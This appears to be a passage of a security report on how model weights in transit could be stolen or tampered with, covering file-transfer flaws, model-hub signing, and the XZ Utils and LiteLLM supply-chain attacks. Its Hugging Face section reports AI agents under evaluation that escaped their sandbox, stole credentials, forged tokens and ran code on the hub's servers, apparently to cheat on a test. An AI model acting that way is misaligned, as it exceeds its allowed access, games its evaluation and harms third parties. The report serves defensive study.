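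There was no patch yet, and Progress did not explain the threat. SecurityWeek's *Progress Prompts ShareFile Storage Zone Controller Shutdown Amid Security Concerns* quotes the company as saying that it had restored access to the cloud service by the evening of 12 July, but that the controllers had to stay off. Progress ended the shutdown on 14 July with patched versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Progress Restores ShareFile Storage Zones Access After Security Warning* reports that the company had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' accounts or data.

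This was a failure of availability. Customers owned the disks and servers but could not reach their files through ShareFile for four days because one supplier had suspended the service. A laboratory mid-transfer would have had to wait or use another route, and would have needed to keep its original copy somewhere other than the controller.

The official record suggests a less serious flaw than the shutdown might imply. According to Progress Software's *Path traversal in Progress ShareFile Storage Zones Controller (SZC)* (2026), an attacker needed an administrator's login to exploit the flaw, and could then manipulate file paths to read or write files elsewhere on the server. CISA's entry in the same record lists no known exploitation. The warning could still have been justified, because an attacker might have stolen a login or bypassed it through another flaw.

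Progress also had little way of knowing what had happened on servers its customers ran. Wolfgang Goerlich, an adviser quoted in IANS's *Progress Software Says Zero-Day Flaw Led to ShareFile Shutdown* (2026), interpreted the shutdown as a way to compensate for this lack of visibility. A finding of "no evidence of access" is less reassuring when the company cannot see most of the places where the evidence would be.

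On 17 August, Progress Software's *Arbitrary file write via path traversal in Progress ShareFile Storage Zones Controller* (2026) disclosed another flaw in the patched versions that customers had installed in July. Progress had reserved the flaw's catalogue number on 17 July, three days after it let customers switch their controllers back on, so it had probably known for a month that patched servers needed another fix. Exploiting this flaw also required an administrator's login, and CISA again listed no exploitation.

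Shutting down can still be the right choice for weights. As a rough rule, it is worthwhile if the chance of theft multiplied by the cost of theft exceeds the cost of the delay. If losing a model would cost a laboratory 1,000 times as much as a four-day delay, a shutdown that prevents the theft is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft exceeds 0.1%. A laboratory can lower the cost of a delay by preparing a backup route.

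Kiteworks, formerly Accellion, made a similar decision in September, advising customers to switch off their systems after US federal authorities warned of an imminent attack. TechRadar's *Kiteworks tells users to shut down servers amid fears of 'imminent' cyberattack* describes a planned nine-hour shutdown. Otto reports that the company used the shutdown to find and fix a critical flaw in a form-filling tool used by about 50 organisations, and that it saw no sign of an attack. The shutdown may have prevented a theft, but nobody outside the investigation can tell how likely one was.

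### NetScaler: the gateway in front

On 27 September 2026 Citrix patched two zero-days in NetScaler, devices that direct network traffic and let staff log in from outside. Help Net Security's *Citrix NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited globally for weeks (CVE-2026-88771, CVE-2026-88772)* (2026) reports that one let a stranger run commands on any device with default settings. The other worked only if an encrypted-connection feature was on, as it is on many remote-access servers.

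Attackers were exploiting the NetScaler flaw long before a patch was available. Help Net Security's *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)* reports that Mandiant and Google knew of dozens of victims in North America and Europe and suspected state-sponsored groups. The intruders planted web shells and used a tunnelling tool to reach the networks behind the devices. The day before the patch, IT suppliers and officials phoned companies to tell them to disconnect, according to TechCentral.ie's *Citrix urges immediate upgrades of NetScaler amid widespread exploitation attempts*. Many of those companies probably had to choose between cutting off remote staff and remaining exposed to attack.

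NetScaler sits in front of other systems, so an attacker who controls it may be able to steal logins or reach the machine that starts a transfer, which holds readable weights. The device itself may hold no checkpoint, because it does not store files for collection. NetScaler can also act as a web application firewall, the kind of device that Team Cymru recommends placing in front of file-transfer software. Adding such a firewall removes some routes into the server but adds another machine whose flaws attackers could exploit.

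Investigators later had trouble working out what had happened. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont warned that Citrix's detection script needed logs that many devices had probably already overwritten, and that the attackers had deleted their traces. Sending logs promptly to a separate system would have preserved more evidence.

### Rejetto HFS: a flaw found with AI

Rejetto HFS is a free program for sharing files from a computer through a web page. When a user logs in, HFS gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user on later visits. HFS signs the cookie to prevent forgery.

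VulnCheck's *Rejetto HFS < 3.2.1 Session Forgery via Predictable Signing Key* reports that HFS made its signing key with Math.random(), a function meant for games and simulations. The function produces each number from an internal state, so a person who sees enough of its output can calculate that state and work out other numbers it has produced. HFS revealed such output to anyone who tried to log in. An attacker could collect a few responses, calculate the signing key and forge an administrator's cookie, even though the signature method was sound.

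VulnCheck credits the discovery of the Rejetto HFS flaw to Zach Hanley of the security company Horizon3.ai, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude and the company's researchers. Rejetto fixed the flaw in July 2026. *Exploitation Hits Rejetto HFS Vulnerability Discovered by AI* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on 5 October. *Hackers Exploit Rejetto HFS to Target Check Point Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that one group later took over an HFS server and used it to relay AI-driven attacks on another company's security products. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 30 November.

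Prompt patching would have stopped every known attack on HFS, since users had more than two months to install the fix. AI-assisted discovery of the flaw helped those who did so. But AI may also shorten the time criminals need to find flaws or to build an attack from a published fix, which would leave future users less time to patch than HFS users had.

### How much fast patching helps

A server is exposed from the first attack until its owner installs a working patch. The owner can shorten this period by installing the patch sooner, but can't control how long the vendor takes to produce it.

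Suppose attackers began using the NetScaler flaw on 5 September, 22 days before the patch. A company that installed the patch after one day instead of ten would have been exposed for 23 days instead of 32, a reduction of only 28%. For CentreStack, where the vendor took two days to release a patch, the same change would have cut the exposure from 12 days to three, or by 75%. Three days is still more than enough time to copy a two-terabyte model.

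Fast patching helps more against attackers who come later. Once researchers published details of one NetScaler flaw, other groups began trying it on any device they could find. In 2025, Huntress saw attacks on Wing FTP Server, another file-transfer program, one day after a researcher publicly described a flaw in it, according to Techzine's *CISA: Wing FTP Server vulnerabilities are being actively exploited*. The vendor had released a fix weeks earlier, so customers who had installed it were protected.

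A laboratory should therefore patch quickly but assume that someone may already have used the flaw. Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, warned NetScaler customers that updating would not remove intruders or make stolen passwords safe again. Measures that do not depend on knowledge of the flaw, such as encryption by the sender and a short list of permitted addresses, are more useful against the first attackers.

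### Do AI laboratories use these products?

Frontier laboratories probably don't send weights through MOVEit or GoAnywhere, in which case a campaign against commercial file-transfer software would miss them. They rent storage from the large cloud companies, which supply their own copying tools, and they can pay for private network links that avoid the public internet.

There is little public evidence of how AI companies transfer model weights. AWS's description of Bedrock starts after a developer has delivered its model and doesn't name the software used to deliver it. OpenAI took o3's weights to Los Alamos in briefcases. Neither account mentions a managed file-transfer product, but two examples are too few to show how several companies move weights every day.

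The rest is a reasonable inference. Cloud tools can copy many large files in parallel and resume after an interruption, which suits a checkpoint of several terabytes. Laboratories already have accounts with the cloud companies that serve their models. The objection is therefore probably right about routine transfers between a laboratory's own training and serving sites.

It is weaker for evaluators, government agencies and customers who run a model on their own premises, because they may ask a laboratory to use whatever system they already have. Most of the known MOVEit victims lost data through another company's server, and the Windchill victims include large industrial firms of the kind that might want a private copy of a model. No public source shows that a laboratory has sent frontier weights to such a customer through a file-transfer product, so this is a possibility to check in each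 contract.

Several of MOVEit's weaknesses can also affect weight transfers that use other products. The most important is that the service can decrypt files for any user it accepts. Cloud storage with encryption at rest often works this way, so an attacker with the right account can download readable weights, just as Cl0p downloaded readable files by posing as a MOVEit administrator. A private link does not prevent this if the attacker can use the account from a machine already connected to the link.

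Customers of a hosted service also depend on the supplier, but in different ways. Citrix upgraded its own cloud services, and PTC's *Customer & Partner Updates* says the company was fixing the copies of Windchill that it hosted. This spares customers the rush to install a patch. But they can't install one before the supplier does, they may not receive the logs they would need to look for a theft, and the supplier can switch the service off, as Progress did with ShareFile.

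Cloud services also rely on signing keys that many systems trust, so the unanswered question about Fortra's licence signatures applies to them. Forgotten copies are as dangerous in a shared cloud folder as on a MOVEit server.

By contrast, flaws in particular web pages do not apply to a storage service that accepts connections only over a private link. Cl0p could scan the internet for a product's login page and try one exploit on every server it found, but strangers cannot reach such a page on a private service. An attacker would first have to get inside one of the connected networks, perhaps through a remote-access gateway like NetScaler, or steal the credentials of someone who works there.

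## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 and the signing of model files

In July 2026 a group of AI agents, models that work through a task by running commands, broke into the model hub Hugging Face. They took little, and Hugging Face found no altered public models. But they obtained private files from a service built to store and distribute models, so the case is closer to weight theft than the file-transfer breaches are.

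Signing model files helps a hub's users check public weights, but it does not keep private weights secret.

### How a model hub works

Hugging Face keeps models and datasets in repositories, folders that record every version of their files. The owner can make a repository public or private. Anyone who knows the name of a public model can download it with a line of code, and some programs do this without the user noticing. People and programs identify themselves with access tokens, long strings of characters used in place of a password. Depending on its permissions, a token may let its holder only read private files, or also upload and replace them.

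The hub also processes uploaded files. When someone adds a dataset, Hugging Face servers called workers open the files so that visitors can preview and search them. The workers handle files from strangers, and in July 2026 they also held credentials for other parts of the platform. Automatic processing gives attackers a way in that MOVEit did not offer, because a file-transfer server can pass a file along without interpreting its contents.

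### From a dataset to the internal clusters

The agents ran on OpenAI models that were under evaluation and had gained internet access through a flaw in an internal package service they were allowed to use. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), concludes that the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test by stealing its solutions.

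According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset on 10 July. It checked that the accounts could upload files, then shared the credentials with other agents.

The next day an agent uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a format for scientific data. An HDF5 file can keep some of its contents in another file. The agent's dataset pointed to files on the worker's disk, and the worker read them and returned their contents as if they were rows of data. This exposed the worker's settings, including passwords and tokens. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that Hugging Face restricted which web addresses a dataset could point to, but not which local files.

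The workers used Jinja2, a template language that fills gaps in a text by evaluating short expressions, and did not limit what those expressions could do. An agent then put Python code into a dataset's configuration, and the worker ran it. The worker had treated untrusted data as instructions, as MOVEit did in its SQL injection flaw.

The agents installed a script that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face and uploaded the results there. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 dataset workers and completely controlled at least one production machine.

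The agents spread mainly by using stolen credentials. Hugging Face ran its programs on clusters, groups of machines managed by software called Kubernetes. A compromised worker could obtain its machine's cloud credentials and use them to request more. Late on 11 July the agents stole a shared credential. According to noze, a configuration error had given this credential administrator rights in several clusters. OpenAI says the agents had administrator-level access to one cluster and a privileged program in another. It says they went from running code on one worker to this level of access in under 13 hours.

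The agents also used a stolen key to join Hugging Face's private network and downloaded four private code repositories. They proposed a code change in one repository, which triggered an automatic test run. The change never became part of the released software. If it had, the agents might have been able to tamper with the systems that deliver other people's models.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The daily counts come from noze.

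| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Preparation on other companies' services |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Running code on workers, spreading to clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

The total therefore includes many actions that did not touch Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The weaknesses were ordinary. Hugging Face wrote that a capable human could have exploited them, and it listed overly broad access and long-lived credentials among them, in a passage skybrian reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

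### Detection and losses

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. The discovery came late. noze reports that several tools had raised alerts, but the company's systems did not rank them highly enough or connect them while the attack was spreading. Most of the damage happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

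The security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July. It fixed the flaws in dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace their own tokens. The wider replacement was sensible because the agents had disguised much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding.

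According to the timeline Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test they were taking. They also read records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no changes to public models, and its published software packages still matched their expected hashes.

These findings come from Hugging Face, the victim, but OpenAI's report agrees with most of them. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check the report's key findings. The accounts differ on one detail. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies) in its source code, whereas OpenAI describes an agent modifying a private repository on a branch that later disappeared. Neither company found that the change reached users.

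The small loss is only weak evidence that Hugging Face's private models were well protected, because the agents were looking for test answers, and a thief looking for weights would have searched for different files. The agents were also more careful than a saboteur would have been. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer quoted by Forlini, said that they made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result.

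### Reading private weights with a valid token

The agents had found the key Hugging Face used to sign some of its tokens, so they could forge tokens that its systems would accept. On 12 July an agent used one to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The theft did not require the user to leak a password or make any other mistake, and an attacker could take private weights the same way.

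A 731-megabyte file could hold a model of about 365 million parameters at two bytes each. A two-terabyte checkpoint is about 2,700 times larger and would take much longer to copy, but a thief with a valid token could download it the same way. Frontier laboratories probably do not keep their closed models on a public hub, but smaller developers do store private models there. A company's internal model store may also combine the same functions as a public hub.

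A laboratory can limit the harm from a leaked token by restricting what it can access and how long it lasts. If an evaluator's token can read only one repository and expires after a day, it is useless to anyone who finds it in a public dataset a month later. These limits don't prevent forgery, because an attacker with the hub's signing key can make a new token with any permissions that key can grant. The hub has to prevent this by keeping its signing keys away from workers that process strangers' files.

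End-to-end encryption protects the weights even if an access token is leaked or forged. The hub then can't preview, scan or run the model, but a laboratory delivering a private checkpoint rarely needs it to. Encrypted model formats such as CryptoTensors build similar protection into the weight file.

### Imitating a public model

An attacker can distribute a malicious model without breaking into a hub. In spring 2026 OpenAI published Privacy Filter, a small free model, on Hugging Face under the name openai/privacy-filter. Someone then created Open-OSS/privacy-filter and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes what followed.

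The copied description contained one important change, an instruction to run start.bat or loader.py. The loader.py script printed fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested it verified the download's integrity. The function actually switched off a security check on the connection, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and sensitive files. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently.

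The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fitted one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count is also a poor guide to the number of victims because the loader could harm only people who ran it on Windows. No one has published a reliable count of infected machines.

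The attackers stored the harmful command outside the repository, so they could change it without altering any file that a scanner or a cautious user might have checked. The same loader also appeared in six repositories under another account. Those repositories had names that borrowed from DeepSeek, Qwen and other well-known models.

An imitation can also lead to the theft of private weights. If a laboratory engineer runs such a loader on a work computer, the attackers may obtain credentials for the laboratory's own storage.

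### Signing and checking a model

A recipient can detect altered files, and files from the wrong publisher, with the signed manifest introduced earlier. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how signing software builds one. The complete procedure has five steps:

1. The developer hashes every file in the model's folder, including its settings and any code.
2. The developer lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
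3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key and sends or publishes the signature with the model.
4. The recipient learns which signer to expect through a route that does not depend on the hub.
5. Before loading the model, the recipient checks that the expected signer signed the manifest, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results.

A two-terabyte model might consist of 400 files of 5 gigabytes each. With 32-byte hashes, the manifest needs less than 13 kilobytes, plus space for the file names. Hashing the model at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes, or about two minutes with eight parallel processes each running at that speed. This adds little to a transfer that may take hours.

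The recipient should also reject files that the manifest does not list, because an attacker could otherwise leave the weights unchanged and add a malicious loader. The recipient must then load the copy that passed the check, ideally from storage that nobody can modify, rather than download the model again, because the new copy would be unchecked.

### How the recipient knows the signer

Whoever created the Open-OSS/privacy-filter repository could have signed it. The files would have matched the manifest, and the signature would have been mathematically valid. A user would have noticed the problem only by checking whether OpenAI was the signer, which requires knowing how to recognise OpenAI's signature.

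Distributing public keys is often the weakest part of a signing scheme. The free-software developer Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, argues that PGP, an older encryption and signing system, at least attempts to solve this problem, which newer tools have abandoned. The problem is easier for a laboratory sending a checkpoint to one customer, because the two can exchange the public key's hash in person or put it in their contract. A developer with millions of anonymous users might publish its signing identity on its own website, but an attacker who took over both the website and the hub could still fool those users.

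Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign files without having to guard a long-lived key. A developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. It also records signatures in a public log, where anyone can look for unauthorized ones. The recipient must know which account to expect, and anyone who takes over that account can sign files as the developer. A laboratory may prefer to sign a private checkpoint with its own key, since a public log entry could reveal when it finished the model.

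Signing does not protect users from a compromised hub if they also rely on the hub to know which signatures to trust. Suppose a hub stores the model, the signature and the developer's public key, and displays a badge marking the signature as valid. An attacker who controls the hub can replace the weights, sign them with a new key, put that key on the developer's page and leave the badge in place. The replaced weights will then pass every check that relies on the hub's information.

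The July intruders did not replace any models, but they forged tokens that Hugging Face's own systems accepted. If a signing service relied on a hub's logins to identify developers, someone able to forge those logins might obtain valid signatures in the developers' names. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), says in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that people who trust a hub can rely on its badge, while others can check the signature themselves. Recipients of important weights should check it themselves, using a signer identity obtained from a source other than the hub.

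### Secrecy, safety and loading

Signing does not encrypt the weights, so an attacker who downloads a signed private checkpoint with a stolen token can still use the model. The attacker can also check the signature to confirm that the model is genuine.

A valid signature also does not show that the model is safe to use. Maruseac points out that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious, and that users find out only when they run it. He also describes an intern who sabotaged a colleague's training run by altering a checkpoint. If the developer signs only the finished model, the signature will be valid even if someone sabotaged the training. Signing each checkpoint when the training program saves it, and verifying the signature before training resumes, would catch changes made in between, but not poisoned training data or a backdoor in the signing software.

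The file format determines whether opening a model can harm the recipient's computer. Many older models use pickle, Python's general format for saved objects, and opening a pickle file can run commands hidden inside it. This is the deserialisation problem that affected GoAnywhere. The safetensors format avoids it by storing only numbers and a description of them, with no commands for the loading program to run. A file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and then the numbers. The loading program could still contain a bug.

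A repository with safe weight files may also contain Python code. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter on Hugging Face* (Martinez, 2026) advises users to leave the trust_remote_code setting off, since it lets Hugging Face's software run such code, and to request an exact version of a repository so that its contents cannot change after a review. Neither measure would have helped someone who followed the fake repository's instructions and ran the loader directly. Martinez also advises loading a new model first on an isolated system without internet access. This would have protected them, because the loader had to download its malware.

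### Adoption of the OpenSSF specification

OpenSSF released the first stable version of its model signing software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the accompanying standard two months later. OMS treats a model as a folder of files, so it works with any format or size. According to OpenSSF's project page, developers can sign with Sigstore, a certificate or an ordinary pair of keys. Because the specification is separate from the software, other programmers can write compatible tools in other programming languages.

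NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, shortly before the stable release. Maruseac said in July 2026 that OpenSSF had been working with Kaggle, a Google-owned hub, whose upload software generates a signature that Kaggle's servers check.

Progress elsewhere has been slower. In April 2025 Google (2025) announced plans to build signing into hubs and into machine-learning frameworks, the software that developers use to train and run models. Fifteen months later, Maruseac still described automatic signature checking by frameworks such as PyTorch as a future possibility. Until frameworks check signatures automatically, signatures help only users who remember to check them.

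OpenSSF is also planning a second version that would combine several signed statements about a model in one file. For example, one might record a test result, and another that a developer made the model by compressing an earlier one. The group has considered putting each statement on its own line, but Maruseac warns that someone could then delete a line. Deleting an unfavourable test result, for instance, would leave every remaining signature valid. One solution would be to sign the complete list as well.

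A laboratory and its customer can already run the command-line tool at both ends of a transfer, whichever hub or cloud carries the files.

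## The XZ Utils backdoor and the software beneath secure copying

Engineers can also copy weights between two Linux machines without a hub or commercial gateway. They usually use scp, SFTP or rsync, which can all send files through Secure Shell (SSH), an encrypted protocol for logging in to remote machines. In March 2024 a software developer discovered that someone had planted a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools. The backdoor gave the attacker control of the SSH server on some systems, without relying on any flaw in SSH.

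### Software that users never chose

When someone copies a file with scp, a server program called sshd, usually from the OpenSSH project, accepts the connection at the destination and decrypts the file. Its dependencies include the libraries it loads, which are pieces of code that many programs share, and any other libraries those load. A library's code runs inside the program that loads it and can do whatever that program can. Because sshd must be able to log in any user, it starts with full control of the machine, and a malicious library inside it has full control too.

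OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, the XZ Utils library. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that Debian and several other Linux distributions modified sshd, the OpenSSH server, so that it could notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The modified sshd loaded a library called libsystemd, which loaded liblzma. Administrators could hardly have avoided installing XZ Utils, because nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

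### How the attacker became a maintainer

For years one person, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how he came to share control. On 29 October 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch, then went on to contribute useful work. Between April and June 2022 people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project over to someone else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and little time. Many of the email addresses appear nowhere else online, so the attacker probably invented these people to pressure him.

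By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. That June another otherwise unknown contributor, Hans Jansen, supplied a speed improvement that later let the backdoor run while sshd was starting. A laboratory that checked Jia Tan's record before February 2024 would have found more than two years of competent work.

### The release archive and the public source

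XZ Utils kept its source code in a public repository on GitHub. For each version, the maintainer also published a release archive, from which most distributions built their packages. These archives normally contain some generated files that are not in the repository, and the attacker took advantage of this:

1. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added test files to the repository with the backdoor's code hidden inside them. A compression project needs damaged and unusual files for testing, so these attracted little attention.
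2. The next day Jia Tan released version 5.6.0. Its archive contained an altered build script, build-to-host.m4, that was not in the repository.
3. When a distribution built a Debian or RPM package for ordinary 64-bit PCs and servers, the script extracted the hidden code and built it into liblzma.
4. When sshd started, it loaded liblzma. The backdoor then redirected RSA_public_decrypt, a function that sshd calls to check a user's login key.
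5. The attacker could now hide commands in the opening of an SSH connection, and the machine would run them without a login.

Anyone who read only the code on GitHub would have missed the script that activated the backdoor.

### Discovery and spread

Freund was using Debian's unstable version, which gets new software first, when he noticed that SSH logins were taking a lot of processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Valgrind, a memory-checking tool, also reported errors. He traced the delay to liblzma, where the backdoor was slowly searching memory for the functions it needed.

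Valgrind errors began appearing in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. On 9 March, Jia Tan released version 5.6.1 with a changed backdoor that avoided them. Freund alerted Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day. The backdoor is catalogued as CVE-2024-3094 and affects only versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

By then the malicious versions had reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, the Fedora 40 beta, and Fedora's development version, Rawhide. Most servers run stable releases, which had not yet adopted them. To speed up adoption, Jansen asked Debian on 25 March to take 5.6.1, and Jia Tan made the same request to Ubuntu on the day Freund raised the alarm. A laboratory whose servers ran stable releases would probably have escaped, but only because Freund investigated a half-second delay and found the backdoor before the next stable releases.

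### What it would expose in a weight transfer

Suppose a laboratory uses scp to send a checkpoint to a machine with the backdoor. SSH encrypts the file in transit, but sshd decrypts it on arrival and the machine writes it to disk. An attacker who can reach the SSH port can copy the readable weights, replace them, or steal any keys stored on the machine. As with MOVEit, accepting connections only from the sender's address would block attackers connecting from anywhere else.

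The laboratory can instead use end-to-end encryption, in which a separate machine encrypts the checkpoint before it reaches the transfer host. The recipient's transfer host stores only the encrypted file, which another machine collects and decrypts. Even an attacker who controls both transfer hosts can't read the weights.

This works only if the attacker can't use the same backdoor on the machines that encrypt and decrypt. Neither should run an SSH server that the transfer hosts can reach. The encrypting machine can open a connection to send the file, and the decrypting machine can open one to collect it, so both need only SSH client software. Freund saw the backdoor activate only in a program started as /usr/sbin/sshd, which suggests that the clients would have been safe. A backdoor in the encryption program would still expose the weights unless a second, independent product had also encrypted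 them.

### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

LiteLLM is a free Python package that programs use to send requests to many companies' AI models. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) cites an estimate of about 23 million downloads a week. On 21 October 2026, attackers published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on PyPI, the main public store for Python packages. LiteLLM (2026) found that its own release system had "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the attackers did not need to imitate the developer.

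According to LiteLLM's post-mortem, quoted at length in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the company accidentally published an internal tool's master key in May. It removed the file containing the key but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get a GitHub access token with an owner's rights over all the company's repositories, then used that token to steal two engineers' tokens.

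On 21 October the attacker pointed the release system at Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. They started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. One leaked key had led to both tokens, so the two-person rule did not provide two independent safeguards.

LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after an earlier compromise in March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to a particular office laptop could publish a release. The company had relaxed this rule earlier in the week of the attack so that engineers could release fixes more often. Keeping the rule would have made the attack harder, though someone with an owner's token might have been able to change the rule.

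The malware ran whenever Python started in an affected environment, even if no program used LiteLLM. It looked for:

- credentials for AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Kubernetes and Docker;
- Git credentials, SSH keys and the private keys of GPG, an encryption and signing program;
- passwords and cookies saved in web browsers;
- login files for the AI tools Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor;
- AI providers' keys in the database of a LiteLLM server.

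ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) also lists TLS private keys and tokens for package services among the credentials that the malicious code in LiteLLM stole. It describes a second component that checked every hour for a new address from which to fetch and run more code.

Cloud credentials stolen from a laboratory engineer's computer might give an attacker access to the storage that holds a checkpoint, and a stolen SSH key might give access to the transfer host. A stolen GPG key could decrypt weights that a sender had encrypted to it. The recipient should therefore keep its decryption key off any machine where people install development packages.

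These attackers may have wanted access to running models rather than weights. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that within about four and a half hours of the release they were testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. A thief looking for weights could have used the same credentials.

### Which defences would have worked

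The two attacks call for different defences. The table assumes that a laboratory had each measure in place before the malicious release appeared.

| Defence | XZ Utils 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version and hash | Safe until someone updates to the bad version | Same |
| Publisher's signature | Delivers the malware | Delivers the malware |
| Rebuilding from the publisher's archive | Delivers the malware | Not tested by this attack |
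| Rebuilding from the official repository | Leaves the backdoor inactive | Leaves the malware out |
| Provenance check on the exact source | Rejects the archive | Rejects the image |
| Three-day delay | Delivers the malware | Blocks it |
| Software inventory | Finds affected machines after disclosure | Same |
| Minimal transfer host | Avoids the backdoor | Avoids the malware |

Pinning prevents surprise updates by telling an installer to accept only one version of a package, preferably checked against its hash. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in 2 hours 32 minutes in March, or about 780 a minute. The package normally had about 1,700 installs a minute, so PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installs took the latest version. The same calculation for October, with about 49,000 downloads in 104 minutes, gives roughly a fifth. More users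 may have pinned their versions after March, although the October figures come from different companies. But a laboratory that had pinned XZ Utils 5.6.1 would have installed the backdoor on every machine, and the hash would have matched each time.

Signatures would have failed in both cases because the attackers controlled the signing. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024) in *xz backdoor*, confirmed that Jia Tan created and signed both malicious archives.

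*Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) describes builds that always turn the same source into bit-for-bit identical files, so independent builders can compare their results. This exposes tampering on one builder's machine. With XZ Utils, every builder who used the malicious archive would have produced the same malicious library, so comparing their results would not have exposed the backdoor. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) makes this point and reports that only 10 of the roughly 61 Debian packages it examined used archives generated automatically from the repository.

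Building XZ Utils from its repository would have left out the altered script, so the hidden code would have gone unused. Comparing LiteLLM's PyPI package with the official source would also have exposed the tampering. ITmedia reports that the package contained three files missing from the source on GitHub. Extra files are harder to judge in projects like XZ Utils, whose release archives legitimately contain many.

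Build provenance is a signed record of which source and process produced a file. A laboratory that accepted only archives built automatically from the XZ Utils repository would have rejected Jia Tan's archive. Jia Tan could then have put the script in the repository, but more people would at least have been able to see it there. In LiteLLM's case, the container image's build record named the lookalike repository. The image would have passed a check that LiteLLM's system had built it, so the recipient's software also has to check the exact repository name, including the hyphen.

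*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes a narrower measure, isolating the phases of a build from one another, and shows that this would have kept the XZ Utils backdoor out of liblzma.

Delaying adoption gives other people time to find malware. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM's October release after 1 hour 44 minutes, and ITmedia reports no harm among users of a GMO Flatt Security service that holds back new packages for three days. XZ Utils 5.6.0 was public for 34 days before Freund's announcement, so a three-day delay would not have helped. A 40-day delay would have, but applying it to security fixes would leave known flaws open for that long, so some update tools exempt those fixes, PyPI notes. Delays also work only if someone else uses the new version and looks closely, as Freund did.

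A software inventory lists the components and versions on each machine. It can't be used to detect an unknown backdoor, but on 29 March 2024 a laboratory with an inventory could have found which hosts had the backdoored versions within minutes. The inventory must include indirect dependencies, since a search of OpenSSH's own requirements would not have found liblzma. After the March compromise of LiteLLM, its *Security Update* (2026) offered scripts that searched old build logs for the malicious versions. A complete inventory provides the same information sooner, which matters when attackers try stolen credentials within hours.

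A minimal transfer host runs only the software needed to move files, so it would have no reason to run Python or LiteLLM. With an unmodified sshd, as Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS already had, it also would not have loaded liblzma through libsystemd. Systemd's developers were already removing libsystemd's dependency on liblzma, and on 5 March 2024 they merged a change that would have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

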